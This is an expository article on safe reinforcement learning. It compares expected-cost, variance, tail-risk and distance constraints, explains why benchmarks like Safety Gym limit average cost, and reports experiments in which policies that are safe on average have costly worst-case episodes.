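# Variance, correlation and other statistical constraints in safe reinforcement learning, compared with distance constraints

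## What can a safety constraint in reinforcement learning limit?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to earn reward. Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks where reward is not all that matters. For example, a robot arm should assemble a product quickly without damaging itself or hurting the people working beside it. Researchers usually write the safety requirement as a constraint that some numerical measure of harm must stay below a limit.

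The designer chooses which number to limit. The most common choice is the average harm over many runs of the task. The designer could instead limit how much the harm varies from run to run, how strongly it correlates with another quantity, how often it exceeds a threshold, or how bad the worst runs are. The designer could also forbid certain situations, such as by requiring a robot to stay at least a metre away from people at all times.

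### Rewards, costs and a budget

At each step of a task, the environment is in a *state* $s$ (for example, the positions and speeds of everything in a room), and the agent picks an *action* $a$. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$, and the agent receives a reward $r$. This setup is called a Markov decision process. The *policy* $\pi(a\mid s)$, usually a neural network, gives the probability of each action in each state. An *episode* is one run of the task from start to finish, and the *return* is the sum of its rewards. The same policy can produce different returns in different episodes because both the policy and the environment can be random.

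A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a second signal, the cost $c$, separate from the reward. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) defends this separation because it is often easier to state a reward and some constraints than to devise a single reward that produces the right behaviour. With a single reward, the designer would have to decide beforehand how many assembled parts would offset one collision.

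For tasks of limited length, Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, write the problem as follows. Over an episode $\tau$ of $T$ steps the rewards add up to $R(\tau)=r_0+r_1+\dots+r_{T-1}$, and the costs add up in the same way to $C(\tau)=c_0+c_1+\dots+c_{T-1}$. The agent must find the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[R(\tau)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[C(\tau)]\le d.$$

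Here $C$ is the episode cost and $d$ is the budget. In the experiments, an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps and the budget is 25. If each step costs either 0 or 1, that budget allows an average of 25 steps with cost 1 per episode.

Achiam and colleagues allow several costs, each with its own limit. They also discount future costs, multiplying a cost $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1. Many programs train on discounted sums while researchers evaluate the result on undiscounted ones, so the quantity an algorithm limits may differ slightly from the one reported.

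### Visitation frequencies

The expected-cost limit has a mathematical property that the other limits mostly lack, and it appears once one describes a policy by where it takes the agent. Let $q_h(s,a)$ be the probability that at step $h$ the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. These numbers are the policy's visitation frequencies, or its occupancy measure; added up over the steps, they give the expected number of visits to each state-action pair. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, need only a short chain of equalities to connect them to the expected cost:

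$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_h c_h(s_h,a_h)\Big]=\sum_h \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[c_h(s_h,a_h)\big]=\sum_{h,s,a} c_h(s,a)\,q_h(s,a).$$

The first equality holds because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, even when the steps depend on one another. The second follows from the definition of expectation. The result is a weighted sum of the frequencies $q$, which the policy determines, with weights $c$ that the task fixes, so expected cost is linear in $q$. If every step in a corridor costs 1 and the agent spends ten steps there on average, the corridor contributes 10 to the expected cost, whether the agent spends ten steps there in every episode or a hundred steps in one episode out of ten.

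Expected return is linear in $q$ for the same reason. Not every table of numbers is a possible $q$, of course. The entries must be non-negative, they must match the starting state, and the probability flowing into a state must equal the probability flowing out of it. These conditions are linear as well. So when the designer knows the transition probabilities and the task is small, the whole constrained problem is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the formula for turning the solution back into a policy: divide each frequency by the total for its state,

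$$\pi_h(a\mid s)=\frac{q_h(s,a)}{\sum_b q_h(s,b)}.$$

The best policy may have to be random, as Efroni and colleagues stress. Suppose a task has a single decision between two routes, and the expected cost must not exceed 25. The short route has a reward of 10 and a cost of 100, while the long route has a reward of 4 and no cost. Always taking the short route would exceed the limit, so the best policy takes it a quarter of the time, which raises the expected reward from 4 to 5.5 at an expected cost of exactly 25. The constraint therefore permits a policy under which one episode in four, on average, costs four times the limit.

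The expected cost is linear in the frequencies of state-action pairs but not in the policy's action probabilities, because the chance of being in a given state at the third step is a sum of products of earlier action probabilities. If the policy is a neural network, the expected cost is even less linear in the network's parameters.

### Gradients, multipliers and trust regions

A linear program over $q$ requires the transition probabilities and has one unknown for every combination of state, action and step, which makes it unworkable for a robot with a camera. Learning methods instead use sampled episodes to adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$, and most of them combine the ideas below.

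The *policy gradient* is the direction in which a small change of $\theta$ most increases the expected return $\rho$. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that

$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial\theta}=\sum_s d^\pi(s)\sum_a \frac{\partial \pi(a\mid s)}{\partial\theta}\,Q^\pi(s,a),$$

where $d^\pi(s)$ measures how often the policy visits $s$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking $a$ in $s$. The useful part is what does not occur in the formula. Changing the policy also changes which states the agent visits, yet no derivative of $d^\pi$ appears, so the agent can estimate the gradient simply by running its current policy. The older REINFORCE algorithm does this with the return actually observed in place of $Q^\pi$, which gives the right direction on average but learns slowly. Put costs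 in place of rewards and the same formula yields the gradient of the expected cost.

A *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda\ge 0$ is a price on exceeding the budget. The method looks for a policy that maximises, and a price that minimises,

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]-d\big).$$

In practice the algorithm alternates between improving the policy and adding $\eta(\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]-d)$ to the multiplier $\lambda$, which is kept at or above zero. With a step size $\eta$ of 0.01 and a limit $d$ of 25, an average cost of 40 raises $\lambda$ by 0.15 and an average cost of 10 lowers it by the same amount. While $\lambda$ is fixed, the agent faces an ordinary task with reward $r-\lambda c$. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give this fit with ordinary methods as a reason for the popularity of expected-cost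 limits. Altman, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, showed that under suitable conditions there is no duality gap between the linear programs, so using the multiplier gives the same optimal value as imposing the constraint directly. That result concerns exact solutions. Tetteh and Fleming point out that with neural networks the multiplier is an optimisation device and does not guarantee that the final policy keeps even its average cost within the limit.

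A *trust region* caps how far one update may move the policy. Some cap is necessary because the estimates come from episodes of the old policy $\pi_k$ and become unreliable far away from it. Achiam and colleagues measure the move by the KL divergence between the new and old action probabilities, averaged over the states that the old policy visits:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_k(a\mid s)}\Big]\le\delta.$$

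For a sense of scale, going from an even choice between two actions to a 57–43 choice in every state uses up a $\delta$ of about 0.01. They also prove that an update which respects the cap, and whose estimated cost is within the budget, has a true expected cost of at most

$$d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected cost, in any one state, from picking an action by the new policy instead of the old. The bound is very loose. With $\delta=0.01$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.1$ the second term is about 140. But if no step costs more than 1, a discounted total can never exceed 100 in the first place. The bound is a good reason for taking small steps, and hardly a certificate for any particular policy.

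### A condition at every step, an expected sum, or another statistic

Wachi and colleagues compare seven common formulations of the safety constraint and divide them into those that limit an expectation and those that require safety with probability 1. Dividing constraints by the quantity they limit is more helpful for comparing a variance limit with a distance limit.

Some constraints must hold at every step of every episode. Formally, $\mathbb{P}_\pi[c(s_h,a_h)\le\xi]=1$ for every step $h$, where $\xi$ is the maximum cost allowed at a single step. A distance limit, for example, requires the robot to stay at least $m$ from the nearest hazard at every step. The constraint does not average over steps, so a single step closer than $m$ violates it even if every other step is safe.

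The constraint $\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]\le d$ limits the total cost per episode, averaged over episodes. It is easy to confuse with a distance limit when the cost is defined by distance. For example, a step might cost 1 when the robot is closer than $m$ to a hazard, and 0 otherwise. The expected cost is then the average number of steps per episode that the robot spends too close, so a budget of $d = 25$ allows an average of 25 such steps per episode. Wachi and colleagues list this case separately, as a "state constraint", and then show that it is an expected-cost limit with a particular cost function.

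By convention, a statistical limit applies to some property of a distribution other than its mean, although the mean is a statistic too. Prashanth and Fu (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, state the general problem as optimising an expectation subject to $G(\theta)\le\alpha$, where $G$ can be a variance, the probability of a bad outcome or a measure of the worst outcomes. Such a limit is incomplete until the designer specifies whether the distribution is of totals across episodes or of single steps pooled together. Variance has been marginal in this literature. Wachi and colleagues leave it out of their theoretical comparison of formulations, though they remark that it is particularly useful in finance.

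### The statistics on one example

Tetteh and Fleming show how a policy can meet a cost budget on average and still have bad episodes. Their example policy incurs zero cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10. The mean cost is $0.9\times 0+0.1\times 100=10$, well below the budget of 25. Their example gives only the costs, the mean and the average of the worst tenth. The other values below are calculated by treating the 100 episodes as the whole distribution.

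The *variance* is the average squared distance from the mean:

$$\operatorname{Var}(C)=\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\mathbb{E}[C])^2\big]=\mathbb{E}[C^2]-\mathbb{E}[C]^2 .$$

The second form gives $0.1\times 100^2-10^2=900$. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which is 30. In the first form, the ten costly episodes lie 90 above the mean and contribute 810, while the ninety with zero cost lie 10 below it and contribute 90. Variance is in squared cost, so 900 is not comparable to a budget of 25, and a variance limit needs its own threshold.

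This is the *episode variance*. The *step variance* is the variance of the cost of single steps, pooled across all episodes. Prashanth and Fu treat the corresponding per-period measure as a separate notion of risk. Suppose that every episode has 1,000 steps and each step has a cost of 0 or 1. Then 1,000 of the 100,000 steps have a cost of 1, so the step variance for the same policy and episodes is $0.01\times 0.99=0.0099$.

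*Covariance* measures whether two quantities $X$ and $Y$ tend to be high together, and *correlation* rescales it to lie between −1 and 1:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y)=\mathbb{E}[XY]-\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y],\qquad \operatorname{Corr}(X,Y)=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(X)\operatorname{Var}(Y)}} .$$

Covariance between steps explains most of the difference between the per-step variance of 0.0099 and the episode variance of 900. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of each pair of terms. A thousand independent steps, each with a one-in-a-hundred chance of costing 1, would give an episode variance of only 9.9. If costly steps are equally likely at any time in the episode, the remaining 890.1 is all covariance, which means that costly steps are concentrated in the same few episodes.

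Correlation requires a second quantity, so suppose the return is 30 in 20 of the episodes and 20 in the other 80, with all ten costly episodes among the high-return ones. The mean return is 22 and its variance is 16. The covariance of cost and return is $0.1\times 100\times 30-10\times 22=80$, and the correlation is $80/(30\times 4)$, or about 0.67. The return therefore tends to be higher in the episodes where the policy does harm. If the costly episodes cost 1,000 each instead of 100, the correlation would still be 0.67, because dividing by the standard deviations removes the scale of the cost. The correlation is undefined if the cost is the same in every episode, because the denominator is then zero.

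The *violation probability* is the share of episodes over budget, $\mathbb{P}(C>d)$, which is 10% here. A limit on it is called a chance constraint and can also be stated as a limit on the *Value-at-Risk*. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) defines the Value-at-Risk as the smallest cost $z$ such that $\mathbb{P}(C\le z)$ is at least a chosen confidence level. For this policy it is 0 at a level of 90% and 100 at 91%, so the policy satisfies a chance constraint that allows 10% of episodes to go over budget but fails one that allows 9%. The violation probability does not depend on how far an episode goes over budget, so it would still be 10% if the ten bad episodes had cost 26 each.

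*Tail cost*, or Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR), does take the size into account. It is the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes,

$$\operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\frac1\alpha\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}F_C^{-1}(u)\,du ,$$

where $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a share $u$ of the episodes does not exceed. For 100 episodes and $\alpha=0.1$, one averages the ten most costly, and the result is 100, four times the budget. Chow and colleagues label the same quantity by the confidence level, 0.9, instead of the tail fraction, and compute it as a minimum over a threshold $\nu$:

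$$\min_\nu\Big\{\nu+\tfrac{1}{0.1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\nu,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

Setting $\nu=0$ gives $0+10\times 10=100$, and setting $\nu=50$ gives $50+10\times 5=100$. Any $\nu$ between 0 and 100 gives this same minimum here, and any $\nu$ outside that range gives a larger value. An algorithm can therefore adjust $\nu$ along with the policy, without sorting the episodes first.

Tetteh and Fleming call a policy tail-safe when the tail cost of its worst tenth of episodes is within the budget. This policy is not tail-safe by that definition, but the result depends on the fraction used. The worst fifth of the episodes costs 50 on average, the worst two fifths cost exactly 25, and at $\alpha=1$ the tail cost is the mean over all episodes, which is 10. A designer who limits tail cost has to choose how much of the distribution counts as the tail, and this policy exceeds the budget for any fraction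 below 40%.

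## Why do most benchmarks limit expected cost or distance?

Few researchers choose among these statistics for each new experiment. They compare algorithms on shared sets of simulated tasks, known as benchmarks, and the best-known benchmarks in safe reinforcement learning conventionally limit the average total cost per episode. The cost usually records that the robot came too close to something or touched it.

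### From a circle on the floor to a budget of 25

OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019, and later benchmarks built on it. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes its tasks, in which a simulated robot drives to a goal, presses a button or pushes a box through a cluttered space. The simulator rearranges the clutter at random before every episode. Some of the clutter consists of *hazards*, circles on the floor that the robot should not enter. Hazards have no physical effect on the robot, so the only consequence of entering one is a cost.

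Let $x_t$ be the robot's position at step $t$, let $h_1,\dots,h_n$ be the centres of the hazards, and let $r$ be their radius. Then the cost is

$$c_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \min_i \lVert x_t-h_i\rVert\le r,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the radius is 20 cm, the robot moves 10 cm per step, and its path passes 9 cm from the centre of a hazard.

| Step | Distance to the centre (cm) | Cost |
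|---|---|---|
| 401 | 31 | 0 |
| 402 | 22 | 0 |
| 403 | 13 | 1 |
| 404 | 9 | 1 |
| 405 | 13 | 1 |
| 406 | 22 | 0 |

Each crossing adds 3 to the episode's cost, so an episode with twelve crossings has a cost of 36. If the hazards lie out of the way in the next episode and the robot makes only four crossings, the cost is 12. The average over the two episodes is 24. Ray and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps and a cost budget of 25 in their experiments, so a policy with this average would stay within the budget.

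The distance limit has now become a limit on the average number of steps that the robot spends too close. Here the limit lets it spend an average of 2.5% of its time inside hazards. The 20 cm distance only determines which steps count as bad. The step at 9 cm from the centre counts the same as the steps at 13 cm, and twelve quick crossings count the same as staying inside one hazard for 36 steps.

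The designer therefore chooses a radius and a budget, and both affect whether the robot passes. With a radius of 25 cm, the steps at 22 cm would also count, so each crossing would have a cost of 5 and the two episodes would have costs of 60 and 20. Their average of 40 would exceed the budget, even though the robot had driven exactly the same way.

Safety Gym also has costs for touching pillars or gremlins (moving objects), touching or moving fragile vases, and pressing the wrong button. Ray and colleagues merge all the costs into one signal in their experiments, so a step on which the robot hits a vase while standing in a hazard still has a cost of 1.

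Two later benchmarks keep the chain but change its parts. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilds Safety Gym on newer software, adds robots and tasks, and keeps the budget of 25. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) extends Safety Gym to robot arms and drones, for which a hazard is a floating sphere. It also adds "ghosts", hazards that slowly move towards the robot.

The budget in GUARD is 0. Since a cost is never negative, its average can be zero only if the robot avoids every hazard with probability one. At that budget, the expected-cost limit and the strict distance limit are the same requirement. Zhao and colleagues report that Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a projection-based variant of it and the Lagrangian methods all struggled to reach zero violations. Algorithms can meet a budget of 25, which may be part of its appeal. Ray and colleagues treat that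 number as an experimental setting and do not derive it from a level of acceptable harm.

### Costs from speed, joint angles and contact

Some costs in these benchmarks depend on speed rather than distance. In the velocity tasks of Safety-Gymnasium, a simulated animal or humanoid earns reward by running, and each step above a speed limit incurs a cost of 1. Ji and colleagues trained Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that here optimizes only reward, on a running robot called HalfCheetah. It reached a return of about 7,014 with an episode cost of 933. With a Lagrange multiplier added, PPO reached a return of about 3,025 with a cost of 0.

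In other tasks in the same benchmark, a pair of robotic hands throws and catches a ball. One joint of the forefinger can move 20 degrees to either side, and a step has a cost of 1 when the joint moves more than 10 degrees. The cost is still 0 or 1 per step, the program adds it up over the episode, and the limit applies to the average.

Ji and colleagues observe that algorithms behave more steadily on the velocity tasks than on the navigation tasks, where results oscillate, and they connect the oscillation with the randomness of the navigation tasks. Average cost describes every episode reasonably well when episodes are similar, but random layouts make it a poorer description. Safety Gym nevertheless made the expected-cost limit standard for tasks with random layouts.

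They also criticise the 0-or-1 cost. A robot that nudges a vase and one that hits it hard both incur a cost of 1, and when several kinds of cost occur on the same step, a merged signal does not show which ones. A graded cost would restore some of this information, and Safety Gym's cost functions are configurable, but the costs would still be averaged over episodes.

DeepMind's earlier benchmark, AI Safety Gridworlds (2017), gives the agent no cost signal or budget. As Ray and colleagues describe it, the agent sees a reward but is scored on a hidden performance function, which measures whether it pursued its objective safely.

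In their 2024 survey, Wachi and colleagues call the expected-cost limit one of the most popular formulations. The second most popular in their account is the "state constraint", which is the same limit with a 0-or-1 cost. Tetteh and Fleming still followed the convention in 2026. None of these researchers counted benchmarks, so "most" is a judgement about the well-known ones and not a measured share.

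### What the benchmark authors give as reasons

Ray and colleagues first argue for constraints in general. System safety engineers try to keep a system away from hazards, the circumstances that lead to harm, and a constraint expresses that directly. With a single reward, the designer would have to subtract a penalty for going near hazards, and nobody can check before training whether the penalty is the right size. If it is too small, the agent learns to accept the harm, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Even a penalty that eventually leads to a safe policy does not keep the agent safe during training.

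They add that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, beyond which a lower cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer, and a budget marks that point. They also conjecture that a cost function may carry over from one task to another better than a reward does, because a rule against hitting people is the same whatever the robot is assembling.

These are arguments for a separate cost with a threshold, but not for limiting the average cost in particular. A limit on the variance of the cost, or on its tail, would also be separate from the reward and have a threshold.

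Ray and colleagues reject limits on the variance of the *return* because these mix up how well the agent does the task with how safely it does it. A delivery robot's return may vary only because some days bring more parcels, which harms no one, and a robot that knocks over one pedestrian every day may have a steady return. This is a good objection, but it does not apply to a limit on the variance of a separate cost. Ray and colleagues also mention limits on the violation probability and on the tail cost as possible extensions of the framework.

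The Safety Gym software also allows other constraints. It supplies a cost at each step, the algorithm determines which function of those costs to constrain, and the designer sets the threshold. A researcher could train an agent under a variance limit without changing the environment. The expected-cost limit comes from the evaluation protocol, the rules Ray and colleagues use to compare algorithms.

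The stated reason for the protocol is that earlier papers had used different environments and evaluation procedures, which made it hard to tell which methods were better. Zhao and colleagues give the same reason for GUARD. The protocol reports the average return, the average episode cost and the *cost rate*, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the total number of steps. With a budget of 25 per episode and episodes of 1,000 steps, a training run stayed within budget on average if its cost rate was at most 0.025. An average is easy to track and allows comparisons between runs of different lengths.

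Ray and colleagues defend the cost rate largely by assuming that equal sums of cost typically mean equal amounts of risk, but they also describe a case where this assumption is doubtful. A training run whose episode cost swings between 0 and 50 has the same cost rate as one that stays at 25, yet they consider the swinging run clearly less desirable. Their example concerns instability during training, but the same arithmetic applies to the episodes of a finished policy.

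A common budget does make results easy to read side by side. Ji and colleagues, for instance, had a small car drive to a series of goals among hazards, with these results:

| Algorithm | Return | Average episode cost (budget 25) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 32.57 | 58.91 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 14.57 | 9.84 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 27.49 | 27.28 |
| CPO | 26.23 | 40.71 |

Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) is the method that CPO extends. Ray and colleagues suggest ranking every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that keeps it. Under that rule, TRPO with a multiplier ranks below PPO with a multiplier because it exceeds the limit by about two steps in a thousand, even though it earns nearly twice the return. The averages come from ten rounds of evaluation, so a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

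### What the mathematics adds

The remaining reasons are inferences about why the convention suited everybody, and the benchmark authors state them only in part or not at all.

An expected sum obeys a Bellman equation, which expresses the cost to come from one state in terms of the cost to come from the next. Write $V_c(s)$ for the expected cost from state $s$ to the end of the episode. Without discounting,

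$$V_c(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_c(s')\Big],$$

where $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to $s'$. (If episodes have a fixed length, the state must include the step number.) Suppose that a robot faces a narrow gap between two hazards. It gets through cleanly with probability 0.8, and with probability 0.2 it drifts and spends three steps inside a hazard. Beyond the gap, the expected cost of the rest of the route is 2. Then the expected cost from the gap onward is $0.8\times 2+0.2\times(3+2)=2.6$.

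The figure is 2.6 whether the robot has so far incurred a cost of 0 or of 24. The agent can therefore learn $V_c$ with the same code that learns the expected return, by training a second network on costs instead of rewards. To limit the violation probability, the agent would also need to know the cost so far, because three steps inside a hazard would put a robot with a cost of 24 over the budget but leave a robot with a cost of 0 far below it.

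Wachi and colleagues come closest to saying that benchmarks limit expected cost because such a limit fits ordinary reinforcement learning methods. They note that the value of the combined signal splits into a reward part and a cost part if both use the same discount factor. Ray and colleagues argue that constrained reinforcement learning works in practice with large neural networks, and they supported this by adding multipliers to TRPO and PPO.

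"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" (2019) reported mixed results, averaged over 18 environments and measured relative to plain PPO. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier had 2.6% of the excess cost but earned 24% of the return. TRPO with a multiplier had 1.8% of the excess cost and 33% of the return, while CPO had 59% and 78%. Standard algorithms can therefore handle limits on expected cost without much redesign, though they may give up most of the reward to stay within them.

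The other mathematical argument for limiting expected cost comes from linear programming. In a small task with known transition probabilities, the limit adds only one row to the linear program over visitation frequencies $q$. In the earlier example of two routes, with rewards of 10 and 4 and costs of 100 and 0, the row is $100\,q_{\text{short}}\le 25$, and the best expected reward is 5.5. Each extra unit of budget allows 0.01 more of the short route and so adds 0.06 to the reward. The program also gives this rate, which is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier. When cost is weighted by the multiplier, the short route is worth $10-0.06\times 100=4$, the same as the long one.

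A strict distance limit fits into the same program as the linear constraint $q_h(s,a)=0$ for every state in which the robot is too close to a hazard. In the example, this constraint forbids the short route, and the reward drops to 4. Linearity is therefore a reason to use both of the limits found in benchmarks. Episode variance cannot be written as a linear function of the frequencies, because two policies with identical frequencies can have different variances.

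This argument explains the benchmarks only indirectly, though. Ray and colleagues do not appeal to linear programming, and their tasks are too large to solve that way. The simplest robot in Safety-Gymnasium has 12 readings from its own motion sensors, and with only ten possible values for each, there are already a trillion states before counting any hazards. Linearity more likely influenced the benchmarks by helping to make constrained Markov decision processes a well-developed theory by the time of Altman's 1999 book. Ray and colleagues later adopted that theory as the de facto standard.

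Benchmarks probably limit distance in large part because it is easy to compute in a simulator. MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind Safety Gym, holds the exact position of every object, so computing the cost takes little more than a subtraction and a comparison. Even the robot's simulated distance sensor works by default from a list of the objects' positions. Speeds and joint angles are just as easy to read off, which would explain why some benchmarks limit those instead. Ray and colleagues expect training to move into the real world, where a robot has to estimate how far away a person is and its estimate can be wrong.

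### Three meanings of "distance"

The distance in a distance limit is the physical distance in metres between the robot and a hazard. Papers on safe reinforcement learning also use the word for two quantities that are not measured in metres.

Trust-region methods cap the KL divergence between successive policies. Zhao and colleagues set the cap at 0.02 for the algorithms in GUARD. KL divergence is not a true distance, because it depends on the direction: moving from a 50–50 choice between two actions to a 90–10 choice gives a divergence of about 0.37, and moving back gives 0.51. The cap also doesn't make a policy safe, because many small updates can still produce a policy that takes the robot through a hazard. Ray and colleagues found that plain TRPO, which has a KL cap but ignores cost, exceeded the cost budget by 13% more than PPO did.

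The other comes from imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy an expert. There, researchers may measure how far the agent's visitation frequencies are from the expert's. If $q_\pi$ and $q_E$ give the shares of time that the agent and the expert spend in each state-action pair, a common measure is the total variation distance,

$$\tfrac12\sum_{s,a}\big|q_\pi(s,a)-q_E(s,a)\big| .$$

Suppose that an expert spends 70% of the time in a hall, 30% in a corridor and none in a hazard, and that the choice of actions within each place can be ignored. An agent that spends 70%, 20% and 10% of its time in these places is at a distance of 0.1 from the expert. An agent with shares of 60%, 40% and 0% is at the same distance, although it never enters the hazard. An agent's share of time in the hazard can exceed the expert's by at most the distance. If the expert never enters the hazard, guaranteeing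 an average of at most 25 hazardous steps in 1,000 by this bound alone would require a distance of at most 0.025.

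## What does a limit on average cost fail to catch?

A limit on average cost does put a ceiling on the bad episodes, though a high one. Costs are never negative, so the worst tenth of episodes can account for at most all of the cost, and therefore

$$\operatorname{CVaR}_{0.1}(C)\le\frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{0.1}.$$

A policy with an average cost of 25 can have a tail cost of up to 250. A designer who limits only the average would have to set the budget at 2.5 to guarantee a tail cost of no more than 25. Researchers usually report the average cost but not how cost varied between episodes, so published benchmark results rarely show how close trained policies come to the maximum tail cost.

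### Five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks

Tetteh and Fleming measured the variation in policies trained with five algorithms that limit expected cost. These were CPO, FOCOPS (a relative of CPO that needs only first derivatives), and versions of PPO, TRPO and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) with multipliers. The tasks were PointGoal1, in which a simple robot drives to goals among hazards; PointGoal2, a harder version; and PointButton1, in which the robot must press the right button while avoiding still and moving obstacles. The cost budget was 25, and each trained policy ran for 100 test episodes, each with a new layout.

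| Algorithm | Task | Training runs | Return | Mean cost | Tail cost (worst tenth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with a multiplier | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO with a multiplier | PointGoal1 | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | PointGoal2 | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
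| SAC with a multiplier | PointGoal2 | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | PointButton1 | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

The tail costs are 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. However, the mean cost also exceeds the budget in eight of the nine rows, so a table of mean costs would already show that those policies were unsafe.

The exception is CPO on PointGoal1, which has a mean cost of 19 and a tail cost of 139. The worst tenth of its episodes contributes 13.9 to that mean, and the other episodes cost less than 6 on average. CPO's return was also only about a ninth of the best return on the task.

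The paper's later experiments add two similar cases on PointPush1, where the robot pushes a box. OQ-SAC, an algorithm that Tetteh and Fleming assembled themselves, had a mean cost of 20 and a tail cost of 204. SAC with a multiplier had a mean cost of 8 and a tail cost of 76. In both cases nearly all the cost fell in the worst tenth of episodes, which is about as uneven as the inequality above allows, and the return was about zero. So the paper contains policies that are safe on average and unsafe in the tail, but in these comparisons of algorithms no navigation policy combined a mean cost within budget with a high return. In most of its navigation results, the algorithms exceeded the average limit itself.

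### Four kinds of stricter constraint

Perhaps a stricter constraint would have helped. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds, in 38 training runs with one random seed each.

- **Feasibility gating** (13 runs). A network learns to predict whether a violation lies ahead. In one version, the agent pursues reward where the prediction is favourable and only tries to reduce the danger elsewhere.
- **Budget as part of the state** (4 runs). The agent sees what fraction of its budget is left. The fraction starts at 1 and falls by $c_t/25$ at each step, and once it is negative a penalty replaces the reward. This gives the agent the memory of past costs that an ordinary expected-cost method lacks.
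- **A multiplier driven by the tail** (12 runs). The price on cost responds to the ten most recent training episodes, either through their tail cost, which for ten episodes is simply the cost of the worst one, or through their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation.
- **A tail estimate for every state and action** (9 runs). A network predicts 32 quantiles of the future cost, and the agent pays a penalty for the highest ones.

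Of the 38 runs, 29 used PointGoal1 and nine used PointButton1. On PointGoal1, Tetteh and Fleming have comparable test results for 17 configurations, including an agent with no constraint, and none of the 17 was tail-safe. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero while the tail cost stayed above about 130. In the families with a multiplier, only settings with a multiplier close to zero kept a high return, and their mean costs were far over budget. On PointButton1, the return was near zero at every level of strictness and the tail cost was between 200 and 420.

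A robot that stalls inside a hazard makes no progress on its task, yet it incurs a cost at every step. Tetteh and Fleming plotted 40 episodes per task for OQ-SAC, and in the navigation episodes with the highest costs, the cost had built up over long stretches. They suggest that hazards may lie where the robot has to go, so penalising danger also penalises the task, but their experiments do not isolate the cause.

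### OQ-SAC and the running robots

Tetteh and Fleming adapted OQ-SAC (optimistic quantile-CVaR SAC) from ORAC, which McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues introduced in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Both methods explore optimistically because an agent trained to avoid rare costs may otherwise explore too little to find a route that is both safe and rewarding.

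Three networks predict the return from a state and action, and three more predict 16 quantiles of the cost. For each cost network, the average of the four highest quantiles serves as its estimate of the worst quarter of outcomes. Let $\bar q$ and $\bar c$ be the average predictions of return and tail cost, and let $s_q$ and $s_c$ be their standard deviations across the networks. The networks disagree most where the agent has little experience. While it collects training data, the agent therefore shifts each action slightly in the direction that increases

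$$(\bar q+2s_q)-\lambda(\bar c-s_c),$$

which gives uncertain actions the benefit of the doubt. The policy itself learns from $\bar q-\lambda\bar c$, without the optimism, plus SAC's usual bonus for randomness. Tetteh and Fleming set $\lambda$ by hand for each task and kept it fixed.

OQ-SAC failed on all four navigation tasks, with tail costs from 204 to 468. The results were very different on four locomotion tasks, where the cost depends on speed.

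| Task | OQ-SAC: return | Mean cost | Tail cost | SAC with a multiplier: return | Mean cost | Tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 0 | 3,255 | 308 | 597 |
| Hopper | 877 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 70 | 97 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
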